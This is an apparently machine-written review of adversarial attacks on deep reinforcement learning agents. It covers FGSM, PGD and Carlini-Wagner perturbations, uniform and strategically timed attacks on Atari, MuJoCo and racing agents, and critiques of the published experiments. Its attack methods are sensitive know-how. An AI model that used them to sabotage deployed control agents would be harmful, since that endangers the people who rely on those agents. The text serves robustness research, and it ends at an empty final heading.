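# Adversarial attacks on deep reinforcement learning agents: timing, steering and transfer in Atari and continuous control

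## How a deep reinforcement learning agent acts, and how its input can be attacked

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The network controls an agent that acts in an environment, such as a video game or a robot simulation, and receives numerical rewards. A training algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that the agent collects more reward. An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make the agent fail. In the most common form, the attacker slightly alters the images or sensor readings that reach the network, without changing the game or the robot itself.

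Research on these attacks grew out of two earlier lines of work. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a single network design on seven Atari games directly from screen pixels and surpassed a human expert on three of them. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a method that needs very little computation to find tiny changes to an image that make a classifier (a network that sorts images into categories) give a wrong answer with high confidence. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) applied that method to Atari agents in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) designed attacks that exploit the fact that an agent acts over time.

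### Observation, action, reward

An agent and its environment interact in a loop. At time step $t$ the agent receives an observation and selects an action $a_t$. The environment returns a reward $r_t$ and moves to its next state, which produces the next observation. The loop runs until the episode ends, for example when the game is over or the robot has fallen.

The state is the full condition of the environment, and the observation is what the agent receives. An Atari agent, for instance, receives the picture on the screen but not the contents of the game's memory.

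An agent's policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that maps observations to actions. A deterministic policy always gives the same action for the same observation. A stochastic policy gives a probability for each action, and the agent draws an action according to those probabilities.

Training aims at a high return, which is the total reward from some moment onward. Most algorithms discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

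$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37 percent as much as an immediate one. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the return an agent can expect from state $s$ if it follows policy $\pi$. The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return it can expect if it first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. A critic is a network trained alongside a policy to estimate either quantity.

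Most of the agents that researchers attack were trained with one of five algorithms. DQN (deep Q-network), the 2013 Atari method, uses a network that outputs a Q-value for each available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest value. During training, Mnih and colleagues counted every positive reward as 1 and every negative reward as −1. Their agent's Q-values therefore estimate a discounted tally of scoring events rather than points on the screen, which matters to an attacker who uses them to estimate damage.

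A3C, TRPO and PPO all train stochastic policies. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), which runs many copies of the agent in parallel and trains a network that outputs the action probabilities and the value of the state. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) introduced TRPO, which limits how far each update may shift the action probabilities. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, a simpler method with the same aim. It clips the training objective so that moving an action's probability more than about 20 percent from its old value brings no further improvement in the objective.

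DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) handles actions that are real numbers, such as the force at a joint. DQN cannot easily do this, because it would have to search a continuous range for the best action at every step. Dividing the range into discrete settings helps little. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* that an arm with seven joints and only three settings per joint already has 2,187 possible actions. DDPG instead trains an actor network that outputs the action directly and a critic that estimates the action's Q-value, and it adjusts the actor to raise the critic's estimate.

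### The two test beds

Atari 2600 games are the older test bed. The raw screen is a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels. Standard preprocessing converts it to greyscale and shrinks it to 84 by 84. It then stacks the last four processed frames into one input, because a single frame of Pong doesn't show which way the ball is moving. The input is therefore 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers, which Huang and colleagues scale to between 0 and 1. In the 2013 work, the agent had 4 to 18 actions to choose from, depending on which of the seven games it was playing.

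The agent usually chooses an action on every fourth frame and repeats it in between. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) limits an episode to 27,000 decisions, or half an hour of play, which is 15 decisions a second. An attacker who wants to alter every observation in real time therefore has about 67 milliseconds for each.

The other test bed is a set of locomotion tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Hopper is a one-legged robot that must hop forward without falling, Walker2d has two legs, HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional cheetah-like runner, and Ant has four legs. The observation is typically a short list of joint positions and velocities, and the action is a list of torques, one per motor. In the versions that Schulman, Levine and colleagues used for TRPO, the hopper's state had 12 numbers and the walker's had 18. In those versions, a hopper episode ended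 as soon as the torso dropped or tilted past a threshold, so the agent could lose all the remaining reward after one bad stretch.

### Perturbations, budgets and access

An observation perturbation changes the agent's input but not the true state. If $x_t$ is the real observation, the victim (the trained agent under attack) receives $x_t + \delta_t$ and chooses its action from that. In Pong, for example, the perturbation does not move the ball, which still follows the rules of the game. The attack does damage only through the action the victim chooses.

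Without a limit on $\delta_t$ the problem would be trivial, because the attacker could simply blank the screen. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, epsilon ($\epsilon$), and a norm, which is a way of measuring the size of the change. Three norms are common:

- The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single input number. A budget of 0.001 lets the attacker move every pixel, but none by more than 0.001.
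- The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes.
- The $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes, so the attacker may spend the whole budget on a few pixels.

To compare the three norms, Huang and colleagues matched their budgets. For an input of $d$ numbers, they allowed a change of $\epsilon$ under $\ell_\infty$, $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$ under $\ell_2$ and $\epsilon d$ under $\ell_1$. With 28,224 inputs and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the budgets are 0.001, 0.168 and 28.2. The $\ell_1$ budget is enough to turn 28 values from black to white and leave the rest unchanged, which a person might well notice.

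The matching favors $\ell_1$ attacks, because any perturbation that fits the $\ell_\infty$ budget also fits the $\ell_2$ budget, and any that fits the $\ell_2$ budget also fits the $\ell_1$ budget. Against any agent, an ideal attacker therefore does at least as well under $\ell_1$ as under the other two norms, so a bigger drop in return under $\ell_1$ is partly due to how the budgets were matched.

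A budget set for one test bed is also hard to apply to another. Atari inputs are all brightness values on one scale, but the components of a low-dimensional observation can have different physical units and ranges, as Lillicrap and colleagues noted. An epsilon of 0.05 might be a large error in a joint angle but a negligible one in a velocity, unless the experimenter first rescales both.

Attacks also differ in when they happen. In a training-time attack, the adversary interferes while the agent is still learning, for example by corrupting its rewards or observations, so that it learns a bad policy. In a test-time attack, the adversary tries to make a competent agent fail after training, when its weights are usually frozen. This literature concentrates on test-time attacks on observations. The survey *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ilahi,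 Usama and colleagues, 2020) also covers attacks on actions, rewards and learned models of the environment.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the victim's network and weights and can compute exactly how each input number affects each output. A black-box attacker has neither, but the label covers very different amounts of knowledge. The black-box attackers in Huang and colleagues' experiments could use the victim's training environment, and in one variant they also knew its learning algorithm and network design, so they could train a stand-in and compute perturbations on it. Ilahi and colleagues call an attacker with such partial knowledge grey-box, and keep "black-box" for one who can only submit inputs and read the outputs. A success rate for a black-box attack is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of attacker the experimenters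 meant.

### The fast gradient sign method

The recipe of Goodfellow and colleagues, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), is easiest to follow for a score that is linear in the input. Let the score be $g(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n$. It might stand for the Q-value of "up" minus the Q-value of "down", so that a change of sign flips the action. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by

$$w_1\delta_1 + w_2\delta_2 + \dots + w_n\delta_n .$$

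Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, each $\delta_i$ must lie between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker picks $+\epsilon$ where the weight is positive and $-\epsilon$ where it is negative, so $\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. Each term then contributes $\epsilon|w_i|$, and if the weights have average magnitude $m$, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$. To lower the score, the attacker reverses all the signs.

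An Atari input has $n = 28{,}224$ values. With weights of size $m = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the aligned perturbation moves the score by 0.001 × 0.01 × 28,224, or about 0.28. If the attacker instead chooses each sign by coin toss, the contributions mostly cancel. The change in score then has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\epsilon m\sqrt{n}$ = 0.001 × 0.01 × 168, or about 0.0017. Both perturbations change every pixel by the same amount, but the aligned one has 168 times the typical effect of the random one. This is why an agent can withstand random noise and still fail under an aligned perturbation of the same size.

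The ratio is $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is how many numbers the attacker controls. The figure of 168 assumes that the attacker can rewrite all four stacked frames at every step. If the attacker can change only the newest frame (7,056 numbers), the aligned shift falls to about 0.07 and the ratio to 84. For a hopper with 12 state numbers, the ratio is about 3.5. Dimension alone gives the attacker little advantage there, so an attack on a MuJoCo agent has to rely more on how easily the task can fail and on larger budgets.

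A neural network is not linear, so FGSM uses the best linear approximation at the current input. Let $J(\theta, x, y)$ be the loss, a number that measures how badly a network with weights $\theta$ does on input $x$ when the right answer is $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ lists how fast the loss rises as each input number increases, and it takes the place of $w$:

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

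FGSM needs only one gradient computation, and for a linear classifier it finds the exact worst-case perturbation within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues applied it with $\epsilon = 0.25$ to a logistic regression model that classified handwritten 3s and 7s, and the model's error rose from 1.6 percent to 99 percent.

An agent has no correct answer to use as $y$, so Huang and colleagues assumed that the victim is good at its task and treated its preferred action as correct. The perturbation therefore pushes the policy away from the action it was about to take. DQN chooses actions deterministically, and a small change of input usually leaves the choice unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. To get a usable gradient, Huang and colleagues converted the Q-values into probabilities with the softmax function, while the victim still played deterministically.

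Researchers disagree about how literally to take the linear picture. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption on image classifiers and found that an image and its FGSM version lie on different linear pieces of the network, with significantly more nonlinearity along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The attack still works, and the sum above still shows how thousands of tiny changes can add up, but $\epsilon m n$ is unlikely to predict the shift in a real network.

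A perturbation with an epsilon of 0.001 is also too small to deliver through an altered video signal. Ordinary images store brightness in 8 bits, in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004. A change of 0.001 is a quarter of one step, so rounding to 8 bits would erase it. The attacker has to change the numbers inside the agent's software, after they have been converted from the image.

### Stronger and sparser methods

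FGSM takes one big step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several small ones and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^k, y))\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any result outside the budget to the nearest point within it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran this procedure on images, using 100,000 random starting points for each, and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients will not find much better perturbations than PGD. Their experiments measured the loss of image classifiers, so they do not establish how these perturbations affect an agent's return.

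The attack of Carlini and Wagner turns the problem round. FGSM and PGD fix the size of the change and maximise the harm, whereas this method fixes the outcome and looks for the smallest change that produces it:

$$\min_\delta D(x, x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta) = \text{target}.$$

$D$ is a distance and $f$ is the network's decision. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) contains versions for $\ell_2$, $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_0$, which counts the changed pixels. Lin and colleagues used the method on agents, with a chosen action as the target. It yields small perturbations but takes much more computation than FGSM, according to *AuxBlocks* (2019). An emulator can wait between frames, so the extra computation hardly matters there, but it could matter a great deal against a live system making 15 decisions a second.

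The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes only a few inputs. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every network output with respect to every input number. JSMA uses it to rank the inputs by influence, alters the top few, and repeats. The benchmark library in *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) alters two inputs per iteration by default.

### Why an agent is not just another classifier

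All four methods come from work on image classifiers, but Lin and colleagues describe two ways in which agents differ from classifiers. First, an agent's actions change what it observes later. A classifier's mistake on one photograph doesn't affect the next, but a Pong agent that moves its paddle the wrong way is also out of position in the following frames and may not recover before the ball arrives. An attacker can exploit this by choosing which observations to alter, with $2^L$ possible selections in an episode of $L$ steps. It can also plan a sequence of perturbations that leads the victim, one action at a time, to a state that the attacker has chosen.

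The other difference is what counts as success. An attack on a classifier succeeds when the label is wrong, but an attack on an agent succeeds to the extent that it reduces the agent's return, and changing an action may not reduce it. In Pong, for example, moving the paddle up or down is about equally good when the ball is at the far end of the court. FGSM and PGD maximize a loss that measures only how far the policy has moved from its preferred action, not how much return the agent would lose by taking a different one.

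In tests by Mohan and colleagues, PGD did not always reduce an agent's return more than FGSM, although it is supposed to be the stronger optimiser. They attacked agents on LunarLander, a simulated landing task with eight-number observations, averaged the return over perturbation budgets from 0 to 0.05, and divided it by the clean return. A DQN agent kept 0.79 of its return under FGSM and 0.85 under PGD. An agent trained with SAC, an actor-critic method for continuous actions, kept 0.97 under FGSM and 0.59 under PGD.

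The DQN gap is small and comes from a single trained agent, so it may be noise. It may also be an effect of the settings. Their PGD takes ten steps of $\epsilon/10$, so an input whose gradient changes sign along the way changes by less than the full budget, which FGSM always uses.

Their PPO agent had learned the landing task badly, and under FGSM its return rose to 1.28 times its return without the attack. FGSM is meant to lower the return by turning the agent away from its preferred action. This depends on that action being the right one, and for this agent it often was not.

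## Experiments that alter every observation

The simplest attack on a trained agent perturbs every observation in an episode. Huang and colleagues ran it in 2017, and Lin and colleagues named it the uniform attack. The attacker computes each perturbation from the current observation alone, so the method carries over from image classifiers almost unchanged. Lin and colleagues called it preliminary for that reason. It ignores the links between successive observations, and an attacker who interferes at every step is easier to detect.

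### The design of the first study

Huang and colleagues used four Atari games: Pong, Space Invaders, Seaquest (a submarine shooter) and Chopper Command (a helicopter shooter). They trained agents with DQN, TRPO and A3C, all using the same network design. For each pairing of game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random starting weights and kept up to three that scored within 80 percent of the maximum over the last ten training iterations. Some pairings, such as A3C on Seaquest, had only one policy that qualified. They report undiscounted returns averaged over ten episodes.

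The attacker had full access to the victim's network and used FGSM, which needs a loss that changes when the pixels change. Huang and colleagues used $J = -\log p(a^*)$, where $p(a^*)$ is the probability of the agent's preferred action $a^*$. This loss has a usable gradient for TRPO and A3C agents because their action probabilities vary smoothly with the input. A DQN agent in effect gives its top action probability 1, so the loss stays at $-\log 1 = 0$ until the pixels change enough that a different action has the highest value. The gradient is therefore zero at almost every input.

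The softmax function replaces this hard choice with graded probabilities:

$$p(a) = \frac{e^{Q(x,a)/T}}{\sum_b e^{Q(x,b)/T}}.$$

Huang and colleagues set the temperature $T$ to 1. Differentiating the loss gives

$$\nabla_x J = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{a \neq a^*} p(a)\,\big[\nabla_x Q(x,a) - \nabla_x Q(x,a^*)\big].$$

The perturbation thus raises the Q-values of the other actions relative to the preferred one, with more weight on the more probable actions. At $T=1$ the weights can be nearly equal. If two actions' Q-values differ by 0.1, their probabilities differ by only about 10 percent, so the attack pushes toward all the alternatives instead of concentrating on the second-best action.

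### Results under the three norms

FGSM lowered the return substantially in all four games and for all three algorithms. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, a budget of 0.001 was in many cases enough to cut the return by half or more, even though a change that small would not show on an ordinary 8-bit screen.

Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the attacker changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient. Under $\ell_1$, the attacker ranks the pixels by the size of their gradient and pushes the top ones to black or white until the budget runs out. Of the three norms, $\ell_1$ reduced the return most for a given epsilon, though the way the budgets were matched favors it.

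In one Pong example, the $\ell_1$ attack drew a false ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball and lost the point. At an epsilon of 0.001, the budget allows about seven pixels to change fully from black to white in each of the four stacked frames. A person shown two balls might well follow the wrong one too, so the agent's mistake is partly a reasonable response to a false picture. The $\ell_\infty$ result is stronger evidence of a defect in the network, because the agent changes its action even though the picture looks the same to a human.

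Huang and colleagues also found that perturbations computed on one agent lower the return of another, though by less.

### Random noise as a control

A drop in return under FGSM could just mean that any disturbance makes the agent play worse. Kos and Song (2017) tested this in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, independently of Huang and colleagues and at about the same time. They trained an A3C agent on Pong with 42 by 42 pixel frames, then added either an FGSM perturbation or random noise to every frame. They drew the noise for each pixel uniformly between 0 and a maximum $\beta$.

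Noise with $\beta$ up to 0.02 did little harm, but noise with $\beta$ of 0.05 or more severely degraded play. This noise has a root-mean-square size of $\beta/\sqrt{3}$, which is 0.012 at $\beta = 0.02$ and 0.029 at $\beta = 0.05$. FGSM succeeded with much smaller perturbations, at epsilon values of 0.001 and 0.005. The agent therefore tolerated noise about twelve times the size of the smaller FGSM perturbation.

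The previous section's linear model predicts a ratio of $\sqrt{1764} = 42$ for frames of this size. The result is compatible with that figure but far too coarse to confirm it. Because the noise wasn't centred on zero, it also brightened every pixel by $\beta/2$ on average, so some of the damage at 0.05 may come from the brightening instead of from randomness.

### Maps of the decision space

Kos and Song also mapped how their agent's choice of action changes around a single frame. One axis of the map follows the direction of the FGSM perturbation, and the other follows a random direction perpendicular to it. At each point they ran the policy seven times and coloured the point by the most frequent action. The map was fragmented, and small shifts of the input drastically changed the chosen action.

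Pong has six actions but only three distinct effects: stay, up and down. Kos and Song merged the duplicate actions and redrew the map, but it was still fragmented. The duplicates also show a weakness in FGSM, because an attack can switch the agent from one "up" action to the other, which counts as a changed action even though the paddle moves as before.

The sampling probably accounts for some of the fragmentation. If two actions have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 throughout a region, the less likely one will win a majority of seven samples about 29 percent of the time, so the region will look speckled even though the policy there is constant. A map of the most probable action, read directly from the network's output, would avoid this problem. The maps also cover only one frame and a two-dimensional slice of a space with 1,764 dimensions, so they illustrate the fragility more than they measure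 it.

### DQN against A3C and TRPO

Huang and colleagues found DQN agents more susceptible than the other two kinds, especially to $\ell_\infty$ perturbations on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Lin and colleagues also found DQN more vulnerable than A3C in most of their five games, but Pong was the exception, contrary to Huang and colleagues' result.

Several choices by Lin and colleagues could explain this, since any of them could reverse a ranking. They used the Carlini-Wagner method, aimed it at the agent's least preferred action, and stopped the search once the change fell below 0.007. They also varied how often they attacked, and they took the network designs for DQN and A3C from different papers.

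Neither study had enough agents to settle the matter. Ten episodes per policy give a fair estimate of how that policy plays, but a claim about an algorithm concerns the next policy it will produce, so the sample size is the number of policies. If DQN and A3C were equally fragile and had three policies each, the three DQN policies would still be the worst three of the six in one game out of 20 by chance. With one A3C policy against three DQN policies, the A3C policy would be the best one time in four. Agreement across three games makes chance a less likely explanation for Huang and colleagues' result, but it doesn't rule out differences in training that affect every game. The team trained TRPO and A3C for 200 million steps each, and DQN for two days.

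The amount of training affects robustness, but researchers disagree about whether more training helps. Lin and colleagues noted that A3C generally plays Atari better than DQN and suggested that stronger agents may be more robust. In the simulated battles of *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (2024), however, a partly trained PPO agent withstood attack better than a fully trained one, and the comparison between A3C and PPO was inconclusive. The attack had little effect on the poorly trained networks because their outputs barely changed under perturbation, but an agent that largely ignores its input is not useful.

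Training length also makes it hard to interpret a result that seems to support Huang and colleagues. In *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness*, Behzadan and Hsu (2019) assumed that the attacker can force any action, without needing a perturbation to cause it. They used CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart for a maximum return of 500. Five forced actions lowered the DQN agent's return by 462.5 points, the PPO agent's by 268.2 and the A2C agent's by 224 (A2C is a close relative of A3C). But they had trained DQN for 100,000 steps, A2C for 500,000 and PPO for a million. Their test also measures how well an agent recovers from a wrong action, not how easily a perturbation causes one.

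FGSM is a poor way to rank agents by robustness. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (2017), the version that Huang and colleagues used did less damage to a DQN variant than an attack based on naive sampling, and a better gradient-based attack did the most. An agent may resist FGSM only because its gradients mislead the attack. In the same paper, Q-learning with radial basis functions, which interpolate smoothly between known points, was more resilient than the deep network. If that result holds, the choice of function approximator may matter as much as the choice of algorithm.

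The ranking of algorithms can also depend on whether damage is measured by points lost or points remaining. *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (2024) compared publicly available A2C and PPO agents on Atari. Under constant FGSM, PPO generally lost at least as many points as A2C. When the attacks came at random moments, PPO's projected scores were higher in most games, though the difference was clear only on Pong. Without an attack, PPO scores higher than A2C in every game, so it has more points to lose.

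*An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) weakly supports Huang and colleagues. In its tests, agents that represent their policy directly, as A3C does and DQN does not, appeared more robust to observation noise, with some caveats. However, noise is different from an attack, as Kos and Song's experiment shows.

### Tests from 2026

*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating the 2017 experiment. It uses the same network design and four games, adds Breakout and Qbert, and includes PPO. FGSM is one of the baselines for the paper's own attack. The table gives average scores without an attack and under white-box FGSM.

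| Game | DQN | A3C | TRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 356 → 34 | 385 → 35 | 416 → 35 | 427 → 41 |
| Chopper Command | 3,556 → 401 | 3,864 → 468 | 3,615 → 470 | 3,843 → 469 |
| Pong | 19.8 → −20.3 | 21.0 → −20.4 | 20.6 → −20.5 | 21.0 → −19.6 |
| Qbert | 17,891 → 165 | 21,840 → 189 | 22,841 → 205 | 2,459 → 210 |
| Seaquest | 2,385 → 17 | 2,857 → 65 | 1,857 → 78 | 2,108 → 74 |
| Space Invaders | 1,005 → 124 | 1,185 → 136 | 1,456 → 138 | 1,653 → 149 |

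DQN ended with the lowest score in five of the six games, but it had also started with the lowest score in three of those five. It kept the smallest share of its original score on Seaquest, where it kept 0.7 percent and the others kept 2 to 4 percent. On Space Invaders it kept 12 percent, the most of the four.

These numbers can't separate the algorithms because the attack ruins all of them. He et al. set an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.5 for Atari, about nine times the $\ell_2$ budget that Huang et al. matched to an epsilon of 0.001. A useful ranking would need budgets at which only some agents fail. In three of the games, most of the black-box results also repeat the white-box averages digit for digit, which looks like a copying error.

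In the LunarLander tests of Mohan and colleagues, the ranking of DQN and SAC reversed between FGSM and PGD. The comparison is also uneven, because their software limits perturbations by $\ell_\infty$ for agents with discrete actions, such as DQN, and by $\ell_2$ for agents with continuous ones, such as SAC. With eight inputs and the same epsilon, the perturbation against DQN can be up to 2.8 times as large in $\ell_2$ norm as the one against SAC. On a simulated highway, neither FGSM nor PGD reduced the performance of any of their three agents by more than about 3 percent.

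Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) made the largest recent comparison, *RobustRLlib*, which covers methods designed for robustness. They trained each method with five random seeds, ran 20 episodes per condition, and found that the ranking depends on the task, the type of disturbance and the specific perturbation. Ordinary algorithms are unlikely to have a more stable ranking. The early results make it plausible that the DQN agents of 2017 were unusually fragile under small $\ell_\infty$ perturbations on some Atari games, but no good evidence supports a general ranking of algorithms.

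### From wrong actions to lost return

A standard identity, which He and colleagues use in analysing their own attack, gives the link between single steps and the final score. Let $\pi$ be the victim's normal behaviour and $\tilde\pi$ its behaviour under attack. Then

$$V^{\pi}(s_0) - V^{\tilde\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(V^{\pi}(s_t) - Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big].$$

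The left side is the return lost to the attack. Each term on the right is how much one action lowers the agent's expected return: the return it could expect from that state if it played normally, minus the return it can expect after taking $a_t$ once and then playing normally. In Pong the term is close to zero while the ball is far away and large just before it reaches the paddle.

Experiments with the uniform attack measure the left side. They therefore show that tiny changes at single steps, each computed without any plan, add up to a large loss over an episode. This was not obvious in advance, because an agent that corrects its mistakes could have kept the terms small.

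The measured loss is a lower bound on what an attacker with the same budget could cause, because FGSM pushes the agent away from its preferred action regardless of how much reward the replacement loses, and it often misses better perturbations within the budget. The attacker may also need to alter fewer steps. An agent that loses a game of Pong has missed 21 balls, and nearly all of the loss measured over more than a thousand steps could come from the few steps before each miss. Kos and Song, and Lin and colleagues, later attacked only at selected steps, and both groups found that a fraction of the steps was enough.

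## Experiments on choosing when to attack

An attacker who alters only some of an episode's observations has to choose which ones. Lin and colleagues wrote this choice down as an optimization problem. For each of the $L$ steps in an episode, a variable $b_t$ is 1 if the attacker perturbs the observation and 0 if not, so the victim receives $s_t + b_t\delta_t$. The attacker may perturb at most $\Gamma$ observations, where $\Gamma$ is much smaller than $L$, and wants the victim's expected return $R_1$ to be as low as possible:

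$$\min_{b_1,\dots,b_L,\;\delta_1,\dots,\delta_L} R_1(s_1+b_1\delta_1,\dots,s_L+b_L\delta_L)\quad\text{subject to}\quad b_t\in\{0,1\},\;\; \sum_t b_t\le\Gamma .$$

Trying every combination of steps is impractical, since there are about $2.6\times10^{23}$ ways to pick 10 steps out of 1,000. The attacker also can't judge the steps one at a time, because each perturbation changes the states that follow. Lin and colleagues instead used a rule of thumb, which they called the strategically timed attack.

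### Attacking when the agent has a strong preference

The rule uses the victim's own output to guess which moments matter. In Pong, a trained agent should strongly prefer one action only when the ball is about to arrive. Lin and colleagues measured the strength of this preference as the gap between the highest and lowest action probabilities:

$$c(s_t)=\max_a \pi(s_t,a)-\min_a \pi(s_t,a).$$

The attacker perturbs the observation whenever $c(s_t)$ reaches a threshold $\beta$, to try to make the agent take the action to which it assigns the lowest probability. An A3C agent outputs these probabilities directly. For a DQN agent, the attacker computes them by applying a softmax with a temperature of 1 to the Q-values.

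Suppose a DQN agent has three actions with Q-values of 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8. The softmax probabilities are about 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, so $c$, the gap between the highest and lowest, is about 0.07 and the attacker waits. With Q-values of 5, 1 and 0, the highest probability is about 0.98 and the lowest about 0.01, so $c$ is about 0.97 and the attacker attacks.

But if every reward in the game were a tenth as large, the second set of Q-values would be 0.5, 0.1 and 0, and $c$ would be 0.17, although the agent faces the same decision. The threshold therefore depends on the scale of the rewards. DQN counts every reward as 1 or −1, which keeps the scale similar across Atari games, but an agent trained on raw scores would need a different $\beta$ or temperature.

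The number of actions also affects $c$. If the best action is worth 1 more than each of the others, $c$ is 0.36 with three actions and 0.09 with 18. In Pong, each movement has two equivalent actions, so a DQN agent that values the duplicates equally can never have a $c$ above 0.5. An attacker who reused a threshold of 0.6 from another game would never attack this agent.

$\beta$ also does not fix the number of attacked steps, so the attacker has to try several values and see what attack rate each one produces, as Lin and colleagues did. They attacked DQN and A3C agents on Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command, and kept the change to any pixel below 0.007, or nearly two brightness levels on an 8-bit screen. On average, the timed attack lowered the return as far as the uniform attack did while altering 25 percent of the observations.

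This figure is hard to interpret, partly because a game has a lowest possible score (−21 in Pong). Where the uniform attack already drives the agent to that score, most of its perturbations are unnecessary, and a sparser attack can easily match it. Lin and colleagues also didn't compare their rule with an attack on a random 25 percent of the steps. Their experiment therefore shows that attacking a quarter of the steps can be enough to match the uniform attack, but not how much choosing those steps by $c$ helps.

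### Timing by the value of the state

Kos and Song made a similar comparison in Pong, using a different rule for when to attack. Their attacker had access to the A3C agent's value estimate for the unaltered frame and injected an FGSM perturbation only when that estimate exceeded 1.4, to disrupt the agent when it was close to earning a reward. With an epsilon of 0.001, the attack injected about 120 perturbations per episode and was very effective. Injecting one on every tenth frame, or about 125 per episode, did much less harm.

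The two attacks used nearly the same number of perturbations, so the difference must come from their timing. The value rule may work better because it picks promising moments, or because it tends to pick several frames in a row, since the value of a Pong position changes gradually. An attack on every tenth frame gives the agent nine clean frames to put the paddle back. Kos and Song didn't test bursts of the same length at random moments, which would have separated the two explanations.

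A high value is also an imperfect sign that the agent is vulnerable, because the damage from an attack depends on how far the value of a wrong action falls below $V(s)$. Just after the agent hits a winning shot, for example, $V(s)$ is high, but no action makes much difference because the point is already safe. Lin and colleagues' $c$ is a better measure of this because it compares actions with each other.

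In a separate test, Kos and Song computed a new perturbation only every tenth frame and reused it on the next nine. This was as effective as computing a new one for every frame. The attack still alters every observation, but the attacker has ten times as long to compute each perturbation. The result comes from one agent on one game with a mostly static screen, and a perturbation might lose its effect sooner in games where the whole screen scrolls.

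Later work used both kinds of sparse attack. *Minimalistic Attacks* (2019) limits the attacker to a few selected Atari frames and, in the extreme case, to a single pixel. *ARB4WM* (2026), a robustness benchmark for agents that use a learned model of their environment, includes attacks on every $n$th frame. These agents carry an internal memory from one step to the next, so an altered frame might still affect them at later steps.

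### Forecasting the damage

Both of these rules look only at the present step. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed to look ahead instead. Their critical point attack needs a predictor, which is a network trained to forecast the next state from the current state and action. It also needs a divergence function $T(s)$, written by hand, which scores how close a state is to disaster. At each step $t$, the attacker does the following:

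1. Use the predictor and the victim's policy to forecast the state $M$ steps ahead if nobody interferes, and compute $T$ for that state.
2. List every sequence of $N$ actions that the attacker could force on the victim, starting now.
3. For each sequence, forecast the state at step $t+M$ again, with the forced actions first and the victim's own choices after that.
4. Compare the two scores. If $|T(s'_{t+M})-T(s_{t+M})|$ exceeds a threshold $\Delta$ for some sequence, force that sequence with Carlini-Wagner perturbations. Otherwise, wait one step and start again.

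In Breakout, $T$ is the distance between the paddle and the ball, multiplied by the probability that the ball is falling. In Pong, the probability is instead that the ball is approaching the agent's edge of the screen. Sun and colleagues set both $N$ and $M$ to 2 because two forced actions were the fewest that made the agent miss. Pong has six actions, so the attacker has 36 two-action sequences to compare.

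The third task was TORCS, a car racing simulator in which the agent controls the steering. Here $T$ is the car's distance from the middle of the track. At each step, the attacker compared 200 steering angles, looking three steps ahead because a wrong turn of the wheel takes a few steps to have its full effect. The method identified the critical moments with 81.5 percent accuracy, and forcing a single action was usually enough to cause a collision or a loss of control.

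Because the fourth step uses the absolute value of the change in score, the rule counts a large improvement as damage. This happens, for example, when the car is drifting toward the edge and a forced action would bring it back to the middle. It is probably rare with a good driver, but a signed difference would avoid the problem.

### Learning when to attack

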